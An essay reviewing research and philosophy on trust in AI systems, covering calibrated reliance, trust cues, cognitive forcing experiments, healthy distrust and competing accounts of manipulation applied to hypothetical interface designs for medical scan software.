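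A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at correcting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected the AI's wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

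Little of this evidence comes from people like the doctor. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, often paid online workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

### Which cues to show people

Users can't see a system's reliability directly, so designers who want accurate trust have to decide which trust cues to show. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call a cue *warranted* if it meets three conditions. A "94 per cent accurate" notice on the doctor's screen would have to be truthful, meaning that the vendor doesn't intend it to deceive. It would have to be relevant, and it might not be if the figure came from patients unlike hers. It would also have to produce well-calibrated trust in the people who actually see it.

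The third condition is the hardest to meet, because it depends on the reader. People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine a cue fall back on rules of thumb, some of which are unreliable. Liao and Sundar mention that people tend to take numbers as a sign of an algorithm's intelligence. An honest and relevant percentage can therefore still raise trust too far, and a designer would have to test it on real users to see whether it does.

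Nobody can avoid using rules of thumb, and Liao and Sundar don't want designers to do away with them. A patient might trust a symptom checker because a regulator has certified it, and this shortcut is sound if the regulator audited the app properly. Designers can also make weak shortcuts more reliable. First impressions tend to stick, for example, so Liao and Sundar suggest telling people how well a system performs as soon as they start using it.

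A dishonest vendor can imitate most cues. To make this harder, Liao and Sundar propose that the industry favour expensive cues, borrowing the idea of costly signals from evolutionary theory. Any firm can print an accuracy figure, but a record of audits or a certificate from an established review board takes time and money. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that favouring such cues could push out small firms with good products.

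Even an expensive cue protects users only if it is harder to obtain for a bad product than for a good one. A polished interface is expensive, but a rich company with poor software can buy one. An independent audit is more useful because poor software might fail it however much the company spends, provided the company can't choose a lenient auditor.

### Attempts to produce accurate reliance

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) described an early attempt to make people more discriminating about AI advice by interrupting them. They suspected that people form a general idea of how competent the AI is and follow it or not on that basis, rather than weighing each piece of advice and its explanation. Doctors use *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, to break such habits.

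In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with its confidence level when that was low. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

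| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI, and across all the meals they did no better than people who saw the advice immediately. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the advice immediately. They seem to have rejected more bad advice partly because they were more likely to reject any advice.

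People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When the AI gave wrong advice on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs clearly improved results only for people who enjoy thinking hard.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. However, asking people to answer before they see the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and 20 of the 22 studies in their review used a procedure of this kind, because researchers can't calculate *a* and *s* without a first answer. Most users see an AI's advice immediately, so they may rely on it less appropriately than those studies suggest.

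A less intrusive method is to show people how sure the system is. Suppose the software that is right in 80 per cent of cases gives a confidence of 90 per cent for two-thirds of them and 60 per cent for the rest, and that both figures are accurate. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time on either kind of case should follow the high-confidence readings and use her own judgement on the others. She would then be right in about 83 per cent of cases, more than either would be alone. This works only if the software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. If it reported 80 per cent every time, the figure would be accurate on average but would not help her decide which readings to follow.

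Evidence is mixed on whether people make good use of displays of an AI's uncertainty. In the experiment with meals, the note about confidence did no better than the explanation alone, and Raees and Papangelis, citing one study, list showing uncertainty as having no effect. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) lists communicating uncertainty among the strategies that have reduced overreliance. These findings may be compatible, because a warning can make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. De Jong also cites work suggesting that chatbots tend not to express doubt, although people rely heavily on such expressions to judge what they are told.

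Giving people something to check may help more. In a 2025 study of language models by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in what the model told them. Users don't need to believe the system to use a source, as they do with a confidence score.

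People still have to look at the source, and those who do may already be more careful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. These correlations can't show whether using the evidence made people more cautious.

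### Systems whose reliability nobody knows

The doctor in the worked example could have looked up how often her software was right, but a chatbot has no comparable figure. The same program may draft someone's letters, explain a tax rule and advise on a family quarrel, and it may do some of these much better than others. Its developer can also change it overnight. Critics can fairly ask what users should match their trust to.

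*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* identifies three assumptions behind judging a system by its test results: that the test data resemble the cases it will meet, that those cases won't change much over time, and that the score captures what users want from it. All three are doubtful for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything. Some answers may not be possible to score at all, because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

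Defenders can reply that users don't need a single reliability figure for the whole system. A developer can test a chatbot on tax questions, publish the results and repeat the test after each update. A user can also follow a link to the tax authority's own page and check the answer without knowing how often the chatbot is right. On a question about her sister, a user might reasonably trust the chatbot to suggest options she has overlooked without trusting its view of which is best.

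Matching trust to reliability is a good answer when someone tests or checks how reliable the system is. Otherwise, the view implies that there is no sound basis yet for raising trust. That will disappoint a company selling a general-purpose product, but it is hard to see what honest grounds the company would have for telling users to trust the product more.

### The cost of slowing people down

Many methods for making people more discriminating take time. A 30-second pause before each of 100 daily decisions adds up to 50 minutes. De Jong points out that professionals often have productivity targets that leave little time for this, and that if a rival sells a similar tool without the pauses, organisations will be under pressure to buy it.

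The benefits may also fade. De Jong suggests that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, much as they dismiss familiar warnings. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, so it can't show whether this happens. The experiment with meals, for example, took participants 15 minutes on average.

One reply is to interrupt people less often. In the worked example, the doctor and the better software disagree in 38 of 100 cases, so pausing only when they disagree would take 19 minutes instead of 50. This would not help in the six cases where both are wrong, and the system would need the doctor's answer first to detect a disagreement. Another option is for the system to adapt to the user's trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that supporting explanations will do more good if people see them only when their trust is low. People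 would then reject fewer right answers, without accepting as many additional wrong ones as they would if they always saw the explanations.

Adaptive designs have to track what users think or how competent they are. De Jong worries that this takes some control away from professionals, who may also resent the suggestion that they need help to think critically. Experts who can already evaluate advice may simply find it tedious when a system withholds it. So the case for friction depends on the user as well as the stakes, and it is much stronger for a trainee reading cancer scans than for someone asking a chatbot what to cook.

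### Accurate trust in a system that serves someone else

A system can also work against a user whose trust in it is perfectly calibrated. An insurer's chatbot might answer every question about a customer's policy correctly but never mention a benefit unless the customer asks about it, because the insurer designed it to save money on claims. A customer who trusts its answers as much as their accuracy deserves may still lose money by missing those benefits.

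The accounts of accurate trust can partly accommodate this. Lee and See say that people base their trust on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and its *purpose*, meaning why somebody built it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* leaves the developer's incentives out of its model because it treats trust in a developer as trust between people. But a defender could include the customer's interest in the contract. If she trusts the chatbot to tell her about everything she is entitled to, it is untrustworthy, and her trust should be low.

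That answer works if she thinks of the right contract and can find out when the chatbot breaks it. She would not learn this from the usual measures. To calculate *a* and *s*, someone has to decide which answers count as right. Researchers decide this in an experiment, but once a company deploys a system, the company often decides.

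## The case for aiming at trustworthiness or distrust instead

A company that decides which answers count as right also decides, in effect, what counts as accurate trust in its product. This is one reason to be suspicious of any attempt to manage users' trust, whether to raise it or to calibrate it. Some critics want designers to focus on making systems trustworthy and let people decide for themselves whether to trust them, while others want designers to encourage some distrust.

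### Trustworthy but not trusted

The philosopher Giacomo Zanotti (2025), in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, argues that people's actual trust should be neither the focus of AI ethics nor a goal for those who design, deploy and assess AI systems. He begins with the psychology of trust, noting that many influences on it may have little to do with whether a system deserves it. A doctor reading chest scans may trust her software less after a bad week, or more because a colleague she admires recommends it. A company that sets its staff a target for user trust therefore gives them many ways to reach it without changing the software, some of them easy. Engineers might also halve the number of tumours the software misses, yet doctors might trust it no more than before because nobody noticed the improvement.

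This is a good argument against using trust as a measure of success. It is weaker against people who want to match trust to reliability, since they already know that the two can differ. Trust also sometimes follows experience. The radiologists who came to accept more of the blood clots their software flagged had presumably learned something about the software.

Zanotti also argues that some widely used ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable and hardly compatible with the ideal of trustworthy AI. OwnYourAI, a vendor that published a summary of his paper, gives the example of human-like features, which can partly deceive users. If honesty is part of being trustworthy, a system that wins trust by deceiving people becomes less trustworthy by doing so.

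But a hospital may also raise doctors' trust by inviting an independent auditor to test its software, and there is nothing questionable about that. Zanotti could reply that a company whose goal is trust will use whatever works, and that deception is often cheaper than an audit. This is a plausible prediction, but it doesn't show that trust is a bad goal for a company with some scruples.

### People who trust may stop checking

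Zanotti's last argument seems the strongest. He worries that trust may lead people to rely on systems without monitoring them, even though the risks are not negligible and are often largely unknown. On some accounts, giving up monitoring is part of trusting. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy*, a study of how AI research spreads between civilian and military uses, quotes the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, who describes trustworthiness as a guarantee that the trusted party will act as expected "without any supervision". Relying on AI without trusting it leaves people some control over how it carries out the task. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether the thing they trust is doing its job.

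Trusting software more can delay the discovery of its faults. Suppose a faulty update makes the doctor's software start missing tumours that she would spot if she examined the scans carefully herself. If she double-checks one reading in ten, chosen at random, the software will on average have made ten such mistakes by the time she catches one. If she has come to trust it and checks only one in two hundred, it will have made two hundred. The software's error rate doesn't affect these numbers, only how long it takes to reach them. If the fault causes one miss a month, she will take ten months on average to find it at the first rate of checking, and nearly seventeen years at the second.

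If a hospital knew how often its software missed tumours, it could weigh that risk against doctors' time and decide how often they should check the results. It can't do this when the risks are largely unknown. *Caveat usor* accepts that people can trust AI systems and that developers should make the systems as trustworthy as possible, but argues that nobody should trust one blindly, however well designed it is, because trusting is always risky.

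However, software saves no work if people check everything it does. A doctor who rereads every scan the software has read gains a second opinion, which may be worth having, but saves no time. *Human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes Fossa's remark that artificial agents take an active part in the organisation of work, as humans do, so it is easy to see why trust may seem necessary.

Someone other than the user can monitor the software. A hospital could compare a random sample of the software's readings with biopsy results each month. A doctor who trusted the software because she knew about those checks would have a better reason than one who trusted it because she had never seen it fail.

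The extent to which trust makes people careless is also unclear. In the experiment Lee and See reported, people who scored high on complacency about automation caught far more of its failures than the others. So the monitoring argument is a good reason why deployers must keep checking their systems, but a less certain reason to keep users wary.

### Giving people evidence

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that it is foolish to aim for more trust in people and institutions. The investors Bernard Madoff defrauded, for example, had trusted him too much. She argued that people need to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which means judging who is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. She also pointed out that an institution can't rebuild trust, because trust is something other people give, but it can be trustworthy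 and provide good evidence that it is. For example, a shop that let her return socks without asking any questions had made itself vulnerable to her, which gave her a reason to trust it.

Suppose a software company promises a hospital £10,000 for every tumour that its program misses. If the program misses 5 tumours a year, the promise costs the company £50,000 a year, and if it misses 40, it costs £400,000. A company that knows its program is bad will hesitate to make this offer, so the offer is some evidence that the company believes its program is good. The promise also gives the company a reason to keep the program good, which a reassuring interface would not.

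Hasselbalch and Søe argue that the emphasis in AI should move from trust to trustworthiness. They say that being trustworthy requires both competence and commitment to doing what others trust one to do. If people and systems are trustworthy, trust in them is well-grounded.

O'Neill and the advocates of calibrated trust both want people's trust in a system to match how trustworthy it is. A designer who aims at calibration may watch users and adjust the screen until their trust reaches the right level, whereas O'Neill wants institutions to supply evidence and people to judge it for themselves. She would reject a soothing voice even if it brought a wary doctor's trust to exactly the right level, because a bad program could have the same voice.

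Still, a trustworthy system doesn't help people if they won't use it. The dermatologists who seldom accepted an AI's corrections needed something besides better software, and evidence might have persuaded some of them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, reports an argument that users need evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee that developer. But evidence is useful only if people can understand it, and a company has to study what they conclude from it to find out whether they do. A company that refused on principle to study its users' trust might publish a long audit without learning that doctors hadn't read it.

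Designers can't avoid influencing trust because, as Liao and Sundar point out, they have to choose which trust cues to show. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations* compares two descriptions of a plant identification app. It recommends saying that the app can identify more than 400 types of plant native to the United States. It advises against calling the app "a botanist you can keep in your pocket" and promising that it can identify any plant and tell users whether it is safe for people and pets. The app is the same, but someone who had read only the second description would be more likely to rely on it to judge whether a plant is safe for their dog to eat. If the makers wrote nothing, people would probably judge the app by its logo or its price.

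Designers therefore can't avoid affecting users' trust. Leaving trust to users could still mean choosing what to show by whether it helps them judge the system, and accepting whatever level of trust results. The makers of the plant app would then have to mention the 400 plants even if this halved their sales.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers say that designers shouldn't aim at trust in machines because machines are the wrong sort of thing to trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues this by testing AI against three theories of trust. An *affective* theory requires a trusted party to act out of goodwill towards the person who trusts it, and a *normative* theory requires it to be responsible for what it does. AI fails both tests because it has no goodwill and can't bear responsibility. It can meet the standard of a *rational* theory, which requires neither, but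 Ryan regards that as an account of reliability rather than trust. He wants the field to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase, and to pay more attention to whether the organisations that use AI, and the individuals in them, are trustworthy.

In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy (quoted by Zanotti, Schiaffonati and colleagues in *Keep Trusting*, 2023). According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, he also expected the phrase to serve "ethics washing", meaning talk of ethics that makes an organisation look responsible without changing what it does.

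Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), also opposes talk of trusting AI, but he starts from what trust does in human relationships instead of from the features a trusted party must have. This approach has some merit. A new babysitter may take more care because the parents have shown that they trust her, but a doctor's confidence in scan software doesn't make it work any better.

Other philosophers defend the ordinary practice of talking about trust in objects. Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, points out that people say they trust their own car because it is almost new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's because it is old and hasn't passed a safety test in years. A philosopher who denies that anyone can trust a car has to explain why so many people think they do.

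*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public attitudes to an AI tool for use during childbirth, agrees with Ryan that only moral agents can be trustworthy. It suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to the people and processes behind it. This explanation fits the car fairly well, since its owner may partly be trusting the manufacturer and the mechanic.

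Zanotti himself defends "trustworthy AI". *Keep Trusting* treats trust in AI systems and trust between people as related but distinct, so a machine's lack of goodwill doesn't settle whether anyone can trust it. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (2024), which Zanotti also co-wrote, says that the category objection depends on two unwarranted assumptions: that trust in AI closely resembles trust between people, and that people who speak of trusting AI mean it literally. Giving up either is enough to answer the objection. If trust in software is a distinct attitude, the software may not need goodwill. If people speak of trusting AI only figuratively, they aren't making a category mistake.

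Other theories of trust suit machines better. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's proposal that to trust a medical AI is to give it "discretionary authority" over questions such as a diagnosis. This is close to Baier's idea of entrusting, and it doesn't require the software to have feelings.

The ethical case against aiming at trust doesn't seem to need the claim that trusting a machine is a category error. If it did, Zanotti's title would make no sense, because he asks for trustworthy systems. His arguments also work if one replaces "trust" with "reliance" throughout. A doctor may rely on software for reasons unrelated to its quality, and she can stop checking a program she merely relies on. Deceiving her is objectionable whatever one calls the attitude it produces. Someone who agreed with Ryan about the word "trust" would still have to decide whether a vendor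 may use a soothing voice to make doctors rely on its software.

The dispute about the word "trust" draws attention to who takes the blame. Duenser and Douglas worry that users who see intentions in an AI system may treat it as a moral agent, which obscures its developers' responsibility and may help them deny it. Freiman, in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, warns that the phrase risks assigning responsibility to things that can't bear it, though he expects people to go on using it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the word "trust" in a broad sense and asks what responsibility developers should take when a technology appears to have betrayed someone's trust.

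Assigning responsibility in advance seems more promising than changing the vocabulary. A hospital manager can blame a system for a missed tumour as easily if it is called "reliable" as if it is called "trustworthy". The patient is better off if the hospital and the vendor have already agreed who is responsible for such errors.

### An accurate score that harms the customer

People who put trustworthiness first may still look for it only in the technology. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, argues that technical standards of trustworthiness are attractive because organisations can act on them, standardise them and audit them. But these standards understate the role of power and vulnerability, which she counts among the defining features of a trust relationship. People who think of trust as a matter of the artefact alone overlook the market, cultural and political power of the companies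 behind it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) adds that many people face AI systems with little choice, voice or recourse. It proposes treating trust in AI as trust in the relationships people have through the system, including those with its developers, deployers and the lawmakers who regulate it.

A score can pass every test of accuracy and security and still leave some of the people it scores worse off. Suppose a health insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 900 each claim £500 a year and 100 each claim £5,500. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average of £1,000, ignoring its running costs and profit. If it can score each customer's risk of illness with perfect accuracy, it can charge them exactly what they will claim. The 900 healthier customers then save £500 each and the other 100 pay £4,500 more, so a more accurate score is worse for the customers likely to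 fall ill.

Even a customer who doesn't know which group she belongs to has some reason for caution. She has a nine-in-ten chance of saving £500 and a one-in-ten chance of paying £4,500 more. These balance out on average, but she bought insurance to avoid this kind of gamble.

Cases like this are awkward for Simion and Kelp, who derive an AI system's obligations from its function. If the score's function is to find expensive customers and it does so reliably, it seems to count as trustworthy on their account, even for those customers. Defining trustworthiness to include the properties of whoever runs the system avoids this problem, but then someone has to examine what the insurer does with the score as well as audit the software.

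### Distrust with good reason

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) define *healthy distrust*, an attitude the insurer's customer might take, as a justified, careful stance towards certain ways of using AI. They observe that much AI research tries to inspire trust and so increase adoption. But a system's design may not be enough to convince someone it affects, and it shouldn't be if the circumstances give her good reason to believe that others are using the system against her interests.

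The customer distrusts how the insurer uses the score, which she can do while believing that every score is correct. She might refuse to share data from her fitness tracker, ask what the insurer will do with the score, or move to a competitor that doesn't use one. She might also be happy for a hospital to use the same software to decide whom to invite for screening.

Paaßen and colleagues add that distrust may be necessary to build meaningful trust. If enough customers withhold their data until the insurer signs a contract not to use the score in setting prices, the insurer has a reason to sign. Customers who then share their data have a specific commitment to trust, and they can sue if the insurer breaks it. If they had trusted the insurer from the start, it would have had little reason to offer the contract.

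*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* similarly argues that, in society as a whole, some distrust, in the sense of scepticism or watchfulness, can prevent misbehaviour and keep institutions in check when people can act on it through proper oversight. Oversight matters because a customer on her own can seldom find out how an insurer uses a score, while a regulator may be able to demand the records.

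According to the same paper, people can trust and distrust something at the same time in different respects. Many questionnaires would miss this. Suppose one contains two statements, "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system", and people rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers reverse the second score, so that 5 becomes 1, and add it to the first. A customer who strongly agrees with both statements then gets a total of 6, the same as someone with no opinion who answers 3 to both.

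Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, recommend considering and evaluating trust and distrust together, but they address a different problem. They want users to keep a healthy amount of distrust alongside their trust because even a useful system makes mistakes, and they hope this will limit both overtrust and disuse. Distrust might well reduce overtrust, but it is less obvious how it would reduce disuse. Perhaps people who expect some errors are less likely to abandon a system when they see one, which would fit the forecasting experiments, where people greatly overestimated the model at first. Peters and Visser base their proposal on an analysis of earlier research, so it still needs a direct test.

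A doctor could therefore have either kind of distrust without the other. She may doubt particular readings from software that her own hospital built to help patients, or she may believe every reading from a program but distrust its vendor for selling her patients' data. More accurate software would address only the first kind of distrust.

### Three rules for lowering trust

In *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* (2021), Claudio Pinhanez, a researcher at IBM in Brazil, argues for building distrust into AI systems because the best way to protect users is to make them aware of AI's intrinsic limitations. The three rules in his title apply to how AI systems present their results. On the doctor's screen, they might mean showing a range from 65 to 90 per cent instead of just 80, reminding her that the software misses tumours, and leaving out any explanation of why it classified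 this spot as cancer.

Exposing uncertainty is the easiest rule to accept, since people who want calibrated trust often recommend it too. Avoiding explanations is the most surprising rule, and Pinhanez says it goes against traditional views. Avoiding them makes sense if explanations mostly reassure people, but not if they help people catch mistakes.

Instilling distrust is harder to defend as a general rule. Many chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so users who take it seriously have equal reason to doubt both. The test for warranted trust also applies to distrust. If a hospital secretly replaced its software with a much better version, and the doctors still distrusted it as much as before because the screen showed the same warning, their distrust would be unwarranted.

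Unwarranted distrust can also do harm, even when the designer meant to be cautious. In the worked example, if a warning frightened the doctor into ignoring the better software, the doctor would get ten fewer cases right per hundred than by following the software.

Pinhanez could reply that most people start out trusting AI too much, so encouraging distrust will usually make their trust more accurate. That may be true of some users, including the people who expected too much of the forecasting model. But the dermatologists who rejected so much good advice already trusted AI too little. A single rule for every system and every user will be wrong for many of them.

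Companies can also profit from distrust. Suppose a patients' charity offers a free program that checks whether an insurer has wrongly refused a claim. The insurer would save money if its customers were afraid to use the program, so it might run an advertisement with the line "Do you really want to leave your health to a machine?" This would sound like healthy distrust but give customers no reason to think the program is bad. If the insurer instead published an honest test in which the program was wrong about three claims in ten, its motive would be just as selfish, but customers would have evidence to weigh.

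## When an attempt to raise trust is manipulation

The insurer's frightening advertisement looks like manipulation and its honest test doesn't, presumably because only the test gives customers a good reason for distrust. But a lot of innocent influence gives people no good reasons either. Someone might wear a smart suit to a job interview to make a good impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of how well he works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses a similar example to argue that influence can be non-rational without being manipulative.

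Philosophers have proposed several narrower definitions. They usually separate what manipulation is from when it is wrong, since a designer might manipulate people and still be justified.

### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) proposes that to manipulate someone is to intentionally and covertly steer their decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it. A manipulator can do this by lying, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that their mother is coming to visit, but lying isn't necessary. A cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level influences diners without their noticing, which Susser and colleagues find plausibly manipulative. They don't say the same of nutrition labels, which encourage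 people to think about what they are choosing.

Guilt trips are the best-known counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Without hiding anything, he tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also takes a nastier case from Moti Gorin, in which someone competing for a promotion openly drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping the rival will relapse.

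Susser and colleagues reply that people whose use of guilt is obvious are usually trying to hide it and failing, so they have only attempted manipulation. This fits a clumsy salesman better than Janice's father, who may be happy for her to know what he is doing. Their reply also makes manipulation depend on what the victim notices. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on their view the salesman hasn't manipulated him, although he did the same thing he would have done to someone less alert. Klenk worries that this shifts responsibility to victims, and that governments would find it easier to teach the public to be watchful than to restrain manipulators.

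A second proposal defines manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if too much of it goes to something that matters little to the decision. Shakespeare's Iago is the usual example, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't justify. In this version, the manipulator must regard the belief or feeling as faulty. Other philosophers judge by whether it really is faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks.

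Nagging is hard for this view to explain. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may get it without giving her parents a single false belief. Noggle raises this difficulty in his Stanford entry. More recently, he has answered that pressure works by getting people to make a different kind of mistake, acting against their own better judgement. That fits parents who buy the phone while still thinking it a bad idea, but parents who decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone may not have made a mistake.

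Other philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book on informed consent, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has neither given him a good reason to take it nor forced him to. This account doesn't cover every case, since Iago can ruin Othello without pressuring him. But most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure, which allows for other kinds.

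Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who doesn't care whether his method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. He imagines Zaire, an online marketing expert who has no plans for children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why the advertisers have targeted her, yet she begins to doubt her decision. The advertisers want her to buy things and don't care whether the advertisements show her any reason to have a child.

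Klenk first described manipulation as careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he drops the word "careless" because it suggests lazy people, whereas a manipulator may plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view. Gorin has defended a similar view. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) questions the usual view that manipulators must bypass or subvert people's ability to reason. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

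The indifference view seems too broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, since they choose whatever gets the child to bed, and on his view the job applicant's suit would probably count as manipulation too. He can accept this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. People who use the word as an accusation will find that hard to accept, because calling a design manipulative would no longer show that anyone had done anything wrong.

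### Four designs for the doctor's screen

Suppose the company that sells the scan-reading software wants doctors to use it more, and its tests show that each of these designs would increase use.

- Design A is a panel of measured error rates. It shows how many tumours the software has missed at this hospital in patients with clear lungs, scarred lungs and so on.
- Design B lets the doctor move the software's estimate up or down by two percentage points.
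- Design C gives the software a woman's name and a warm voice that apologises for mistakes.
- Design D explains each estimate by the spot's size and ragged edge, which counted a little. It leaves out which scanner took the picture, which counted most. The hospital uses one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, so the software has learned to treat pictures from it as suspicious.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
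|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: measured error rates** | No | No | No | Yes, if the company would have shown anything that raised use |
| **B: small adjustments** | Probably | Only if the company wants doctors to overrate their own adjustments | No | Yes, if the company added them only to raise use |
| **C: name, apologies and warm voice** | Yes, if doctors don't notice the effect on them | Yes, if the company wants doctors to have feelings that software doesn't merit | Only if the voice makes it awkward to refuse advice | Yes, if the company chose them only to raise trust |
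| **D: misleading explanation** | Yes, if the company concealed the scanner's role | Yes, if the company knows that the explanation misleads | No | Yes, if the company chose it only because it reassures, even without knowing what it left out |

The verdicts on the error rates differ because only the indifference view depends on why the company chose to show them. The company might have tested the panel against a photograph of a smiling surgeon, and would have used the photograph if doctors had liked it better. The doctor would still get true and useful information from the panel, so it seems odd to say that it manipulates her. But Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that indifference is better than an account based on exploiting people's vulnerabilities at explaining why showing them how an algorithm works can be manipulative.

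His definition is easier to accept because it covers what a manipulator does and leaves open what it takes for somebody to *be* manipulated. The company may act manipulatively even if the doctor is not manipulated, because she has good evidence and uses it well. The company's motive still matters to her, because a company that shows error rates only while they help sales will probably remove them after an update that makes the system miss more tumours.

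Allowing small adjustments increases use of the model, as it did in the earlier forecasting experiments, but the doctor can see only the control and not why it works. Susser and colleagues ask whether such an influence is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct it. If people reject a better model because they have seen it make mistakes, the control bypasses their error without explaining it, much as the cafeteria bypasses a liking for cake. But a doctor who understands how little a two-point adjustment can change has no false belief, so on the trickery account nothing is wrong. That would change if the company put "You decide" above the control, hoping she would think her adjustments mattered.

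The company might say that it added the control because doctors sometimes know things the software doesn't. This would be a good reason to rely on the combined estimate, and on the indifference view the company wouldn't be manipulating anyone if that really was its purpose. But two points would hardly be enough for a doctor who knew something important. The researchers in the forecasting experiments had a better defence, because they also told participants how far off the model usually was. That gave participants a reason to use the model that was unrelated to the control.

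The accounts also disagree about the warm voice, for a different reason. Everyone can hear it, but a doctor may not notice that she questions the software less when it speaks kindly. On Susser and colleagues' account, the manipulation ends once she notices this and can allow for it. On the trickery account, what matters is whether the voice gives her a faulty belief or feeling. When a colleague apologises for missing a tumour, his regret is some evidence that he will be more careful. Software can apologise and make the same mistake on the next scan, so any reassurance the doctor feels is misplaced unless somebody has fixed the fault. If she merely finds the voice pleasant, she need not have any faulty belief or feeling, and the voice is more like the applicant's suit. It would count as pressure only if the software sounded hurt when she overruled it and she began accepting its advice to avoid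 this, as the patient took the drug to please his doctor.

Whether the misleading explanation is manipulation depends on what the company knows. If its managers know about the scanner and leave it out to reassure doctors, the explanation is both hidden influence and trickery. But suppose the managers don't know what drives the estimates, and their engineers tried ten styles of explanation and kept the one that doctors liked best. Nobody concealed anything or meant to give doctors a belief that he thought false, so this isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account. It is manipulation on the indifference view, because the company chose the explanation without caring whether it showed doctors anything true about the estimate. Someone who judges trickery by whether the belief really is faulty could agree. A healthy patient who has an unnecessary biopsy because of the scanner suffers the same harm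 in both cases.

Well-meaning managers could also leave out the scanner's role because they think the software is accurate overall and fear that doctors would overreact. If they are right about its accuracy, they would be using a false belief about how the software works to support a true belief that it is accurate. They could instead show doctors the scanner's role together with the test results.

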